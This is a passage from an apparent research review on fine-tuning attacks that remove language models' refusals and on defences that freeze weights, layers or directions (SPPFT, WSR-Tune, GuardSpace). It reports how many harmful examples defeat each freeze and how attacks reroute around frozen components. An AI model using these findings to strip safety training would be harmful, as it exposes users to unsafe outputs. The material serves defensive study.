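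The SPPFT freeze did best on gemma-2b-it, where it preserved 12% to 19% of refusals, but freezing the other band did better in one of the three runs. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the other band preserved slightly more refusals overall. None of the results on the four models is good evidence that the location of SPPFT's band mattered against this attack.

All four SPPFT bands also leave at least the first six layers unfrozen, so an attack confined to the bottom layers could avoid the bands completely. In a separate LoRA test on the six main models, Lee and colleagues trained only the first four layers on the 100 harmful examples. Refusals fell to between 0.00 and 0.32, and Llama-Guard classified 50% to 95% of the responses as unsafe.

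These results limit what a company using SPPFT could promise, though they don't contradict the method's earlier success with ordinary instructions and backdoor data. A frozen band of layers that protects refusals while a customer teaches the model an ordinary task may give almost no protection when the training examples are harmful.

### Fewer unsafe answers

The prefix freeze, which covers every layer up to the transition depth, reduced the share of responses that Llama-Guard judged unsafe on all six models, a benefit not visible in the refusal counts. The share fell from 0.89–0.95 to 0.23–0.63 on OLMo-2-13B, but only from 0.94–0.98 to 0.89–0.92 on Llama-3.1-8B.

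Freezing the same number of layers at the other end had little effect on most of the models, so the position of the freeze mattered, even though the freeze didn't preserve explicit refusals. Qwen2.5-14B is a partial exception because freezing the other end also made its responses safer, and the ranges for the two freezes overlap.

Many of the safer responses were odd rather than helpful. When asked for a program to steal a company's data, the partly frozen Llama model repeated the request and added that doing this was highly illegal and unethical. It gave no program, but it also used none of the refusal phrases on the list.

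This happened much more often with some models than with others. Of 300 responses from each partly frozen model, Llama-Guard rated 161 from OLMo-2-13B as safe even though they contained no refusal phrase, but only 27 from Llama-3.1-8B. Without the freeze, the numbers were 24 and 12. Lee and colleagues also tested these responses for degenerate (nonsensical) text, and only one of the 535 across all six models failed.

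The freeze made the attack less damaging, but even in the best run, on OLMo-2-13B, 23% of responses were unsafe after the attack, compared with none before it.

### How many harmful examples a freeze can take

Lee and colleagues also varied the dose, the number of harmful examples in the training data. The freeze was much more likely to work at smaller doses. The table shows the low doses at which they compared the two kinds of freeze on five of the models.

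| Model | Harmful examples | Refusals, no freeze | Refusals, layers up to transition depth frozen | Refusals, same number frozen at other end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.16–0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 0.10–0.18 | 0.95–0.98 | 0.30–0.50 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.21–0.52 | 0.01–0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.33–0.60 | 0.26–0.35 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 0.05–0.13 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.80–0.87 |

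The Llama result is the study's best evidence for freezing. Fine-tuning on five harmful examples removed almost all refusals from the ordinary model, but the partly frozen model refused about as often as before. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the model preserved only 16% to 24% of refusals, so training fewer weights can't explain most of the benefit.

The freeze protected the models against only small numbers of harmful examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, the protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. On OLMo-2-7B, it held at 25 examples but failed at 100. Tulu and Qwen kept only part of their refusals at 25 examples.

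The Yi result is weak evidence about where to freeze, because freezing the other end worked almost as well. For OLMo-2-13B, Lee and colleagues couldn't test the benefit at five or ten examples, since neither number removed the model's refusals even without a freeze. A defender would therefore have to measure the safe range separately for each model. The number of examples that works on OLMo-2-7B would be far too high for Llama-3.1-8B.

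These results also come from one training recipe. More passes through the same examples, a higher learning rate or a different set of harmful responses could change the limit. All the attacks used PKU-SafeRLHF, with at most 100 harmful examples, so the study doesn't establish how many are safe in general. Lee and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose a freezing method report the number of harmful examples at which it fails, as well as the range where it helps.

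### A few harmful examples among many harmless ones

Lee and colleagues tested the more realistic case of mixed data on Llama-3.1-8B. Either 5, 15 or 35 of the 100 training examples were harmful, and the rest taught the model an ordinary task. They again compared training with no layers frozen, with the first 18 frozen and with the last 18 frozen.

| Harmful share | Refusals, no freeze | Refusals, first 18 layers frozen | Refusals, last 18 layers frozen | Unsafe, no freeze | Unsafe, first 18 layers frozen |
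|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.00–0.10 | 0.74–0.92 | 0.02–0.06 | 0.78–0.94 | 0.08–0.16 |
| 15% | 0.00–0.02 | 0.08–0.14 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.82–0.98 | 0.42–0.66 |
| 35% | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.64–0.86 |

When 5% of the training data was harmful, the freeze made a large difference on both measures. It preserved most refusals, and 8% to 16% of responses were unsafe, compared with 4% to 5% before training. When 15% of the data was harmful, most explicit refusals had disappeared and around half of the responses were unsafe.

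The freeze didn't prevent the model from learning the task. Lee and colleagues measured learning by the average negative log-probability of correct answers that the model hadn't seen in training, where lower is better. It was 1.942 before training. With 5% harmful data, it fell to 1.44–1.53 without a freeze and to 1.52–1.56 with one. At the midpoints of these ranges, the partly frozen model kept almost nine tenths of the improvement achieved without a freeze.

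This loss in learning is reasonable given that most refusals are protected, although the measure doesn't show how good the model's own answers are. The loss might also be greater for a task that differs more from what the model already knows. Freezing the last 18 layers allowed better learning, with a score of about 1.36, but didn't usefully protect the refusals.

The number of harmful examples may matter more than their share. The freeze held when five of 100 training examples were harmful, and it also held when Llama was trained on five harmful examples alone. Without harmless data, the freeze held at ten harmful examples but had collapsed at 25, and fifteen falls between the two. The two experiments therefore suggest a similar limit.

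Lee and colleagues kept the total at 100 examples throughout the mixed-data test, so their results can't separate the effect of the number of harmful examples from that of their share. If the number matters more, a large data set could exceed the limit with a tiny harmful share. For instance, 25 harmful examples would make up only 0.25% of a set of 10,000. But thousands of harmless examples might dilute the effect of the harmful ones.

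### Would a larger freeze work?

One response to the failure at 100 examples is to freeze more layers. Lee and colleagues froze all but the last two layers, or all but the last one, and trained with 100 harmful examples, as in the main test.

Even with a single trainable layer, four of the six models (Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi) refused only 0% to 11% of the prompts. OLMo-2-7B refused 66% to 73%, and OLMo-2-13B refused 90% to 96%, with no responses judged unsafe in any of the three runs.

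With one trainable layer, Qwen explicitly refused only 7% to 10% of prompts, but Llama-Guard classified at most 3% of its responses as unsafe. For Llama, it classified 45% to 62% as unsafe. Freezing all the other layers can therefore prevent most harmful answers on some models, but a company couldn't assume that it would work on a new one.

Freezing all but one layer may also leave too little of the model for the customer to train. The mixed-data test did measure task learning, but with only 18 layers frozen, so it doesn't show whether a model with one trainable layer can still learn something useful.

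### Which customers can a freeze protect?

The evidence supports freezing mainly for customers who don't intend to remove refusals. When the training data was entirely harmless, Li and Kim preserved refusals by freezing neurons, and SPPFT did so by freezing layers. Wei and colleagues' results show that freezing isn't guaranteed to preserve refusals for every choice of weights and training recipe. Freezing the right layers can also help when a few harmful examples enter the data by accident, as the 5% test on Llama showed.

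The freeze doesn't protect a service from someone who wants to remove the model's refusals, because that person chooses how many harmful examples to upload. Raising the number from five to 25 defeated the freeze on Llama-3.1-8B. The company running the service could screen the data first and use the freeze to limit the damage from the few harmful examples that get through. This might work against careless customers and crude attacks, but an attacker could upload many innocent-looking examples of the kind that got past Qi and colleagues' GPT-4 judge.

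## How can refusals disappear while the frozen weights stay unchanged?

A frozen weight multiplies its input by the same number after fine-tuning as before. Training the other weights can still change that input, or change how the rest of the model uses the result, and either change can stop the model from refusing. Researchers have found signs of both in attacked models. Wei and colleagues didn't look for either in their freezing experiment, so their explanation of why it failed remains a conjecture.

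### A toy model of a refusal

In a hypothetical model far simpler than any real network, a harmful prompt sets a detector d to 1. The model multiplies d by a weight of 3 to get a refusal score, 3d. It refuses if this score exceeds a compliance score c, which starts at 1. A defender freezes the weight of 3, and an attacker fine-tunes everything else.

| | Detector d | Frozen weight | Refusal score 3d | Compliance score c | Result |
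|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | refuses |
| Training raises c | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | answers |
| Training lowers d | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 1 | answers |

Training would probably do some of both. Suppose d and c are trainable numbers. A small change in d moves the gap 3d − c three times as far as the same change in c, so gradient descent lowers d three times as fast as it raises c. The refusal ends when d has fallen to 0.4 and c has risen to 1.2, since 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

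Freezing the weight hardly slows this down. For a small step, the gap closes at a rate proportional to the sum of the squared effects, which is 3² + 1² = 10 with the weight frozen and 11 with it trainable. The freeze therefore reduces initial progress by only one eleventh.

In a layer y = f(Wh), freezing W fixes the function but not its input h or how later layers use y. Freezing every layer from the first up to some depth also keeps h the same in those layers for any given text, so an attacker can change only the later layers. Freezing only a band of middle layers, or scattered weights as Wei and colleagues did, lets an attacker change both the input to the frozen weights and how later layers use the output.

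### Where the idea of alternative pathways comes from

Wei and colleagues took the idea of new routes around the frozen weights from research on a different kind of training. Andrew Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI model, stops producing toxic language after training on machine-generated pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. (This is a different team from the Lee and colleagues who tested layer freezing.)

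Each unit in GPT-2's MLP layers has a key vector k and a value vector v. The unit computes m = f(k · x) from the current activations x and adds m · v to them, so the key controls when the unit is active and the value controls what it adds. The researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's activations, then picked out the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the classifier's toxic direction.

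The researchers trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely. The model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic value vectors barely changed. Small changes spread over earlier layers had shifted the activations away from the toxic keys, so the toxic units became less active. In the toy model's terms, training lowered d without changing the weight. When they strengthened the keys of just seven toxic units, toxicity returned to 0.458 and the model stayed as fluent as before.

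Wei and colleagues applied this idea in reverse. If safety training can bypass toxic parts of a model without erasing them, a fine-tuning attack "may create alternative pathways" around the parts that produce refusals. That is a reasonable guess, but the GPT-2 study doesn't test it. In that study, Andrew Lee and colleagues undid the alignment by editing weights directly, not by fine-tuning, and they looked at avoiding toxic language rather than refusing requests.

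*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej, Lee and colleagues, 2024) later corrected the account of GPT-2. The team took models without DPO training and set the 256 most toxic units to their average activity after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Most of the effect came from slight shifts in units throughout the MLP layers. After training, between 52% and 58% of all units pushed the activations less towards toxicity and the rest pushed them more, which left a net reduction.

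The word "pathway" may therefore suggest something too distinct, because a way around the frozen weights could consist of many thousands of small adjustments. If fine-tuning attacks work like this, which Yang and colleagues didn't test, freezing a few percent of the weights would leave nearly all those adjustments available.

### Harmful prompts still stand out after an attack

Jungseob Lee and colleagues, who ran the layer-freezing tests, looked for something like the toy model's detector. They trained probes (linear classifiers) at four depths in each original model to separate 200 harmful prompts from 200 harmless ones, then applied the probes unchanged to the attacked models.

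They report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC after attacks of various sizes was between 0.89 and 1.00, but they measured this on the same prompts they had used to train the probe, which inflates the result. On new prompts, it was between 0.82 and 0.94, while a classifier that used only the words of the prompts reached 0.81.

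The probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, but its original threshold often no longer separated them. After attacks with 100 harmful examples, accuracy at that threshold was 60% or less in 49 of 72 combinations of model, depth and training run, where guessing would give 50%. The attacks had shifted the scores of harmful and harmless prompts in the same direction, often so far that the probe classified nearly every prompt as harmless. The same can happen in the toy model. If d is 0.2 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, the ranking is perfect, but 3d is at most 0.6, below the compliance score of 1.

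A defender can repair some of this by resetting the threshold using only harmless prompts. On new prompts, this raised average accuracy on Llama from 60% to 71%, with harmful and harmless prompts weighted equally. Resetting the threshold improves detection of harmful prompts but doesn't make the model refuse them.

Most of the separation between harmful and harmless prompts comes from pre-training. In a control experiment, Lee and colleagues trained probes on three base models that had never been aligned and measured AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.94, compared with 0.95 to 0.98 for the aligned versions. The survival of this separation is therefore little evidence that anything added by alignment has survived, or that the model's safety mechanism is still there but disconnected.

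Other evidence also suggests that alignment leaves a trace. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) found in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* that after later training had weakened a model's alignment, renewed alignment training restored it faster than the original training had produced it. Their experiments don't show where in the weights this trace lies.

### Weaker signals and stronger compliance

In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) come closest to measuring the toy model's two changes separately. They ran two attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, one with ten openly harmful examples and one with ten innocent-looking examples that changed how the model described itself. Both attacks raised the average harmfulness score from nearly 1 to about 4.5 out of 5.

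In the model fine-tuned on the harmful examples, a probe could still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in the middle layers, but its performance dropped sharply above layer 19. The probe worked about as well at every depth in the model fine-tuned on the innocent-looking examples as it did in the original model. The two attacks had similar results but different effects inside the network. Jungseob Lee and colleagues saw no such drop on Llama-3.1-8B, where the AUROC stayed high even at layer 24, so the drop may depend on the model or how the probe was built.

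Leong and colleagues also examined the scores the model gives possible first words before converting them into probabilities. The harmful examples lowered the scores of typical refusal openings such as "Sorry" by 7.0 on average, and the innocent-looking ones by 3.9. Both attacks raised the scores of helpful openings such as "Here" by about 4. Most of this increase came from the last MLP layer and from attention layers above layer 23. There, support for a helpful opening outweighed the refusal signal from lower layers, much as a higher c does in the toy model.

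These measurements come from one model with nothing frozen. They show that fine-tuning can both weaken a refusal signal and outweigh it, but they don't show which of these changes would still be possible under a given freeze.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* supports the distinction between detecting harm and acting on it. Moving a model's activations along one direction made it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while moving them along another made it refuse without changing how it classified the request. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on its internal representation of harm. *HARC (2026)* finds that the two concepts are also separable under prompts written to get around refusals. One such prompt suppressed the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact, while another suppressed both. A defence that protects only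 the detection of harm would not stop attacks that suppress only the refusal signal.

### How the damage moved when the lower layers were frozen

To find where in the model an attack disables refusals, Jungseob Lee and colleagues returned to activation patching, the method they had used to choose which layers to freeze. It replaces the attacked model's activations at one layer with the original model's. If the refusals don't come back, changes in later layers are overriding the original activations.

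On Llama-3.1-8B with nothing frozen, patching at layer 15 had restored most refusals, so the attack's changes to the layers above weren't enough on their own to end refusals. Lee and colleagues then froze different numbers of layers, counting from 0, and repeated the attack and the patching. The table gives the transition depth, the shallowest tested layer at which patching restored enough refusals.

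| Frozen layers | Transition depth in three training runs |
|---|---|
| none | 15 in all three |
| 0–5 | 15 in all three |
| 0–11 | 15 or 18 |
| 0–17 | 27 or 28 |
| 0–23 | 29 or 30 |
| 0–27 | 30 or higher |

Some of this shift was inevitable. Frozen layers produce the same activations in both models for the same text, so patching there does nothing. If layers 0 to 17 are frozen and the attack still succeeds, the transition depth must be at least 18. But the depth rose further than freezing alone required. Even with the original activations patched in at layer 24, the attacked model hardly ever refused, so training had changed the last few layers enough to turn an intact signal into an answer. The attack had previously depended on damage lower in the network, but now it worked by overriding the intact signal near the top.

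Patching in the other direction gave the same result. Copying activations from the attacked, partly frozen model into the original model at layer 28 reduced refusals from at least 93% to zero. With activations from a model fine-tuned on harmless data, the original model still refused 78% to 85% of prompts, so copying from a fine-tuned model doesn't by itself explain the effect.

The remaining layers also changed more, which partly made up for having fewer trainable weights. As the freeze grew to cover the first 28 layers, the total size of the weight update fell to 55% of its original value, but the average change in each trainable matrix rose to 157%.

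The evidence for relocation is weaker outside Llama. On each of the other five models, Lee and colleagues measured the transition depth for only one freeze. On Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the transition was two layers above the frozen part, which is little more than the freeze guarantees. It was two or three layers above on OLMo-2-13B, four on Yi-1.5-9B and between four and nine on Qwen2.5-14B. All five attacks succeeded through the upper layers, but only the Llama results show the damage moving well beyond the edge of the freeze. Patching also replaces everything a layer passes on, so it can't show which circuit or weights form the new route.

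### When the last layers could not override a refusal

Training only the last layer did not fully override the signal in the two OLMo models, which kept most of their refusals. With the last two layers trainable, OLMo-2-7B still refused 33% to 50% of harmful prompts after training on 100 harmful examples, and OLMo-2-13B refused 71% to 78%.

Why the OLMo models resist better than the others remains unknown, but a shortage of trainable weights doesn't explain it. When Lee and colleagues made the first two layers of OLMo-2-13B trainable instead of the last two, the model refused only 1% to 3% of prompts. Changing the signal in this model's first layers was evidently much easier than overriding it in its last.

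### Did the same thing happen to the scattered weights?

The patching results make the conjecture about alternative pathways more plausible, but they come from an experiment in which Jungseob Lee and colleagues froze whole layers and trained on harmful examples. Wei and colleagues instead froze scattered weights and trained on ordinary instructions. Even their largest freeze left about two billion weights trainable, so training could probably have weakened the refusal signal, outweighed it, or both.

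Wei and colleagues' result has other possible explanations. The safety scores may have missed weights that refusals depend on, or the training may have damaged the model's general ability. Patching the original model's activations into the fine-tuned models one layer at a time would show at what depth refusals could still recover.

### The first few words of a response

An explanation in terms of layers leaves out the order in which a model writes. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that alignment mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. The probability of a whole response is a product over its tokens:

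p(response | prompt) = p(y₁ | prompt) × p(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × …

Suppose a model begins a harmful answer with probability 0.01 and, once it has begun, completes it with probability 0.9. The probability of a complete harmful answer is then 0.009. If fine-tuning raises the probability of beginning to 0.95 without changing how the model continues, the probability of a complete harmful answer rises to 0.855.

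Real models behave somewhat like this. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues made the unaligned base model begin its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. They also found that the next-token probabilities of aligned and base models along harmful answers differed far more at the first few tokens than later.

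Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples also changed its output probabilities most at the start of the response. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates.

Huang and colleagues connect this pattern to a formula in which each token's contribution to a change in alignment depends on the probability of the text before it, which is usually higher near the start of a response. But at every position, the probabilities of all possible preceding texts add up to 1, so this dependence alone doesn't prove that early tokens matter more overall.

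Freezing some weights doesn't keep the first-token probabilities from changing, because they depend on the whole network. In the toy model, the probability of starting with a refusal is 1 / (1 + e^−(3d − c)), where 3 is the frozen weight. Before training, d and c are both 1 and the probability is 0.88. It falls to 0.27 if training raises c to 4, or to 0.40 if training instead lowers d to 0.2.

Qi and colleagues constrained the probabilities instead and left all the weights trainable. Their training loss multiplies each token's usual gradient by

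2 / (1 + rᵝ)

where r is the token's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, and β sets the strength of the constraint. The factor is 1 at the start of training and shrinks as the token becomes more likely. They used β = 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If a token becomes ten times as likely as before, its gradient shrinks to 48% at the first position and 2% at the next four, but only to 89% later in the response.

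After training with this loss on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary training. The model could still learn useful tasks, though its accuracy on school mathematics problems was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary training. These results are direct evidence that limiting how much training changes the opening tokens can preserve refusals. All three attacks came from Qi and colleagues' earlier work, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would fare against an attacker who designs data to get around it.

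Changes to the opening tokens can explain only part of the loss of refusals. Leong and colleagues started their attacked models' responses with part of a refusal and let the models continue. Even after 50 tokens of refusal, the models produced unsafe responses about half as often as they did without it. Fine-tuning had also changed what came after the first words, so an attacker might be able to train a model to start with an apology and then answer the harmful request.

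## Does freezing directions work better than freezing individual weights?

Wei and colleagues froze only individual weights, so their experiment doesn't answer this question. Working out how to freeze ActSVD's directions takes only a few lines of algebra, though, and later researchers have tested similar methods. In the one direct comparison, protecting directions worked barely better than freezing weights. Some newer methods protect refusals much better, but they mostly restrict how a layer responds to certain inputs instead of keeping its output fixed along certain directions.

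### How to freeze ActSVD's directions

The derivation below isn't in Wei and colleagues' paper, but it needs only ActSVD's projection. Let the r columns of U be the safety directions of a weight matrix W. From here on, ΔW means the change that fine-tuning makes to W, not the safety-critical part of W. Before fine-tuning, the layer's output along the safety directions is UᵀWh, and afterwards it is Uᵀ(W + ΔW)h. The two are equal for every input h exactly when

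UᵀΔW = 0

To enforce this, the training program replaces each proposed update G with (I − UUᵀ)G. The result has no component along U, because UᵀU = I and so Uᵀ(I − UUᵀ)G = UᵀG − UᵀG = 0. The program should project the final update, not just the gradient, because optimizers such as Adam rescale each entry separately, which can bring back a component along U.

Suppose the protected direction is (1, 1)/√2 and a training step would add 0.2 to the top-left weight of a two-by-two matrix. With the projection, the step instead adds 0.1 to that weight and subtracts 0.1 from the weight below it. Both weights change, but their sum stays the same, so the output along the protected direction does too.

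Freezing six directions in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix fixes only 0.15% of its degrees of freedom, because UᵀΔW = 0 imposes 24,576 equations on 16.8 million weights. By comparison, Wei and colleagues' smallest freeze of individual weights covered 9.61% of the model. Customers and attackers alike would keep almost complete freedom to train. In the toy model, training could still raise the compliance score c along any of the other 4,090 directions.

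The freeze fixes UᵀW, but earlier layers can still change the input activations X, so the output along the safety directions for actual text, UᵀWX, can change too. In the two-by-two example with W = diag(2, 1) and safety direction e₂, the freeze holds the second row of W at (0, 1). A token with activations (0, 4) then has a second output of 4. If fine-tuning changes the earlier layers so that the same token has activations (0, 1), the second output falls to 1.

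### Two tests of nearly the same freeze

*SaLoRA* (2025) applies this projection to a LoRA adapter, so the layer's weights become W + (I − UUᵀ)BA. The columns of U are the leading singular directions of the layer's outputs on harmful prompts, much as in ActSVD. SaLoRA also initializes the adapter to suit the customer's task. The paper reports that the model keeps its safety alignment and still learns the task well.

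Other teams had less success with SaLoRA. Kim and colleagues ran it with 32 safety directions per matrix and trained on ordinary tasks. They measured the average ASR over four sets of AdvBench requests, one plain and three rewritten by automated jailbreak methods. After Llama-2-7B-Chat had trained on the GSM8K mathematics problems, the average ASR was 30.75% with SaLoRA and 25.86% with plain LoRA. On the 13B model, SaLoRA lowered it from 21.59% to 17.82%, but accuracy on GSM8K also fell, from 48.60% to 38.44%. SaLoRA had a lower ASR than plain LoRA in only two of eleven comparisons with different models, tasks and safety data. The researchers who developed GuardSpace, a later defence, couldn't reproduce SaLoRA's success either. In a preprint of *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, they report that it did worse than every other method they tried, and they left it out of their tables.

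These failures don't show the effect of the projection alone, since SaLoRA's starting values may have caused some of the damage. Kim and colleagues compared protecting ranks with freezing weights more cleanly, because they used full fine-tuning without an adapter. They protected ranks by preserving the leading output directions of WX on safety data. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on GSM8K, along with two further freezes that use a different score.

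| What training could not change | Average ASR | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 20.78% | 41.17% |
| leading safety ranks | 15.11% | 39.42% |
| safety-critical weights | 15.77% | 40.33% |
| weights with the largest safety gradients | 9.17% | 40.41% |
| rotated coefficients with the largest safety gradients (WSR-Tune) | 6.90% | 38.99% |

Freezing directions instead of individual weights lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by another 0.66 percentage points and accuracy by 0.91 points. Each method was trained only once, so a gap this small is not evidence that freezing directions works better. The choice of weights made ten times as much difference, since freezing those with the largest safety gradients lowered ASR to 9.17%.

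Kim and colleagues don't say how many ranks they preserved, and preserving more might have given better protection. Wei and colleagues' last step removes the directions that also serve utility. Kim and colleagues don't mention this step when describing their rank test, and SaLoRA's projection doesn't include it. Nobody seems to have published a test of a freeze that does. *LSSF* uses an ActSVD-style projection, but to fuse models rather than to freeze anything.

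### WSR-Tune rotates the weights before freezing them

Kim and colleagues designed WSR-Tune (weight space reparameterization) because they think individual weights are the wrong units to freeze. If the information behind refusals is spread over many weights, fine-tuning can still overwrite the ones that aren't frozen. They therefore express each matrix in new coordinates, chosen to concentrate more of that information in fewer numbers, and freeze some of those numbers.

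To find the coordinates, they run the model on harmful prompts paired with refusals and collect the inputs to each weight matrix in a table H. An SVD of HHᵀ gives a full set of input directions u₁, u₂, …, ordered by how active they are on this text. With these directions as the columns of U, the rotated matrix is

W̃ = WU

The coefficient W̃ᵢⱼ measures how strongly output i responds to the input pattern uⱼ. The rotation loses no information, because multiplying W̃ by Uᵀ gives back W. Kim and colleagues score each coefficient by the size of its gradient, |∂L/∂W̃ᵢⱼ|, added up over the refusals. They freeze the highest-scoring 10% in each layer and train the rest.

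ActSVD's directions belong to a layer's output, whereas WSR-Tune's belong to its input. Freezing an ActSVD direction fixes one combination of outputs for every input. WSR-Tune fixes one output's response to one input pattern, and it can protect different patterns for different outputs.

For example, suppose the first row of W is (2, 0) and refusals mostly produce inputs along (1, 1)/√2. Freezing the first output's coefficient for that pattern keeps the sum of the two weights at 2, but training can still change the row to (1.5, 0.5). The input (3, 3), which follows the protected pattern, still gives 6 even though both weights have changed. The input (1, −1), which is at right angles to the pattern, now gives 1 instead of 2.

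On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rotation added little. Freezing ordinary weights chosen by the same gradient score gave 11.61 of WSR-Tune's 13.88 points of improvement. The remaining 2.27 points came with a 1.42-point drop in accuracy.

Some of that difference may also be chance. Kim and colleagues tried a version of WSR-Tune that reorders each layer's outputs and flips some of their signs. In theory, this doesn't change which coefficients the method freezes or how the others train, but ASR was 8.38% instead of 6.90%, so results apparently vary by a point or more between equivalent runs. ASR also rose and fell between 5.06% and 8.07% as they raised the frozen share from 1% to 50%.

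Freezing 1% of the coefficients gave 6.82%, about the same as freezing 10%. A very small set of coefficients may matter most, or the rotation may help by itself, because Adam-type training behaves differently in rotated coordinates. The ablation doesn't include a run with the rotation and no freeze, which would distinguish between these explanations.

The rotation looks more useful in another of their experiments, on what they call a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B. Full fine-tuning left this model with an average ASR of 53.84%. Freezing 10% of its ordinary weights reduced that to 33.95%, and freezing 10% of the rotated coefficients reduced it to 14.67%. Freezing half of the ordinary weights reduced it only to 18.43%.

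Kim and colleagues tested whether the frozen coefficients cover safety-related activity more than other activity, using new examples of refusals and mathematics problems. In the rotated coordinates, the frozen part covered 53.0% of the squared size of the activations on refusals and 35.9% on mathematics. For ordinary weights, the figures were 32.1% and 28.7%. The rotation makes the freeze more selective, but much of what it protects is still used for both refusals and mathematics, as we would expect from Ponkshe and colleagues' objection to subspace defences.

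The customer tasks used for this training were all harmless: mathematics, medical and science questions, and sorting news articles. One appendix uses BeaverTails, which contains harmful material, but only takes refusals from it to choose the coordinates and coefficients. Even after full fine-tuning on the mathematics dataset GSM8K, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered none of the plain AdvBench requests, so the whole 20.78% came from the rewritten ones. WSR-Tune may be a good way to limit accidental damage, but these results don't show how well it would work against training on harmful examples.

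### GuardSpace blocks changes on harmful prompts

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* reports a harder test of its method, GuardSpace, which freezes safety-relevant components and restricts how a LoRA adapter can respond to harmful prompts.

To choose what to freeze, GuardSpace collects the inputs X that harmful prompts produce at each weight matrix W and forms the covariance matrix C = XXᵀ. It then takes the SVD of WC and multiplies by C⁻¹, which splits W into components ordered by their importance on these prompts. ActSVD decomposes WX instead, so GuardSpace emphasizes strong input patterns more than ActSVD does. An input pattern three times as strong as another counts three times as much in WX but nine times as much in WC.

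The 128 least important components become the adapter's starting values, and the others stay frozen in the main matrix. As with plain LoRA, the adapter can still learn something that counteracts the frozen components, so freezing them does not guarantee that their effect is preserved.

GuardSpace's other part closes this gap. An SVD of C also finds the input directions that the harmful prompts never use, which form the null space of C. A projection P onto these directions goes in front of the adapter, so the trained part of the layer computes BAPh instead of BAh. For the harmful prompts in the calibration data, PX = 0 and therefore

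BAPX = 0

The adapter adds nothing to the layer's output on these prompts, however it is trained. If every trained matrix has such a projection, the inputs to later layers on these prompts don't change either. The first layer's output on a calibration prompt stays the same, so the next layer receives the same input and produces the same output, and so on to the end of the network. ActSVD's output-side freeze doesn't keep layer outputs fixed in this way.

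The guarantee is exact only for the calibration prompts, and it may not be exact even for those. The researchers used 520 prompts for the projection. If these average more than eight tokens each, they contain more tokens than a typical matrix has inputs (4,096), and the prompts probably use every input direction at least a little. The projection then has to include some directions that the prompts use only slightly.

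To test GuardSpace, the researchers trained models on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful by default. They gave the models new malicious prompts, and the harmfulness score is the share of responses that a moderation model flagged as unsafe. They also tested each part of the method separately on two models and two tasks.

| Protection | Llama-2, mathematics | Llama-2, news | Mistral, mathematics | Mistral, news |
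|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain LoRA | 56.0% | 17.6% | 60.0% | 54.8% |
| frozen components only | 52.0% | 58.8% | 61.6% | 57.6% |
| null-space restriction only | 5.2% | 6.0% | 14.8% | 16.4% |
| both | 3.6% | 2.4% | 12.4% | 11.6% |

Freezing the safety-relevant components did almost nothing by itself, and in three of the four cases the score was higher than with plain LoRA. Nearly all the protection came from the null-space restriction. This matters for anyone hoping to freeze ActSVD's ranks, because it shows that fine-tuning can still remove the model's refusals after a defence has identified and frozen important components, so the defence also has to control what training adds.

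With both parts in place, GuardSpace remained effective as the number of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data rose to 200. The other examples were mathematics problems. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had a harmfulness score of 4.4% before fine-tuning.

| Harmful examples in 1,000 | Harmfulness, plain LoRA | Harmfulness, GuardSpace | Accuracy, plain LoRA | Accuracy, GuardSpace |
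|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8% | 2.8% | 24.6% | 26.0% |
| 50 | 40.8% | 1.2% | 27.2% | 28.6% |
| 100 | 56.0% | 3.6% | 23.8% | 28.0% |
| 150 | 34.0% | 2.8% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| 200 | 60.0% | 2.4% | 24.6% | 24.4% |

The plain LoRA scores vary a lot, so single figures here deserve some caution, but GuardSpace's scores stayed low in every run with no clear loss of accuracy. GuardSpace also did well on newer models. On Llama-3.1-8B, its score after training with 100 harmful examples was 12.0%, compared with 74.0% for plain LoRA and 9.6% before fine-tuning.

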